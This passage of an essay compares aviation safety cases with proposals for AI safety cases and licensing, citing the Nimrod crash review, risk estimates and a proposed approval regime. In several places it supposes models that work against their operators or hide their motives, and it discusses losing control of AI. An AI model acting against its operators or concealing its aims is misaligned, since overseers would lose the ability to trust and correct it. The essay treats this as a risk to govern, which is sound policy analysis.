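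Others reply that people can't yet prevent an AI from turning against them because they don't know how, and that alignment research exists to find out. They see this as no reason to lower the standard of evidence, just as nobody would lower the standard for bridges because engineers had not yet learned to build them. In their view, the comparison with aviation is useful because it shows how far AI safety falls short of that standard.

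Both sides are partly right, because the word "adversarial" covers both models that work against their operators and hostile users. Whether a model works against its operators depends on how people train it, so better methods might remove that problem, and the reply about missing skill is strong here. But even a perfectly trained model would have hostile users, and aviation has never produced a failure rate for attackers either. For hostile users, an AI developer can fairly ask to rely on the kind of evidence that aviation uses for electronic attack, which concerns how difficult an attack is.

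None of this justifies accepting a higher risk. Some researchers think a safety case could bring the risk from very powerful but poorly understood AI down to between 1% and 5%, and they agree that this would be horrifying by aviation's standards. If catastrophic system failures occur once in 10 million flight hours, the chance of one on a ten-hour flight is one in a million. A 1% risk is 10,000 times higher, and unlike airline passengers, the people exposed to it would not have chosen to take it.

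Aviation's own record also gives reason to doubt safety cases. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the type was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they had not done the thinking that a safety case requires.

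Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped introduce safety cases, think the remedy is a stricter kind of safety case, with arguments strong enough that no overlooked doubt would overturn them. Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on checking structured arguments about losing control of AI, because the underlying science is so immature. Cotra wants outside investigators first to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. The two positions are compatible, because a strict argument about a payment cap is possible now, but there is very little evidence on which to base one about a model's hidden motives.

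Someone must also have the authority to refuse approval. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for the largest AI projects, modelled partly on the FAA. A company would need permission before a large training run and again before release, and scrutiny would continue afterwards. Salvador acknowledges serious obstacles, including companies that release models without permission, tests that are not reliable enough, and the difficulty of specifying the requirements a model must meet before release.

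The lack of good numbers need not delay such a regime. The US government issued its first type certificate in 1927, 55 years before the FAA adopted the figure of one in a billion. In between, inspectors could demand drawings, check that the aircraft matched them, and refuse a design that looked dangerous. They also learned a great deal from crashes, which each killed at most the people on board and a few on the ground. An AI regulator could copy the inspections from the start, but could not count on early AI failures being so small.
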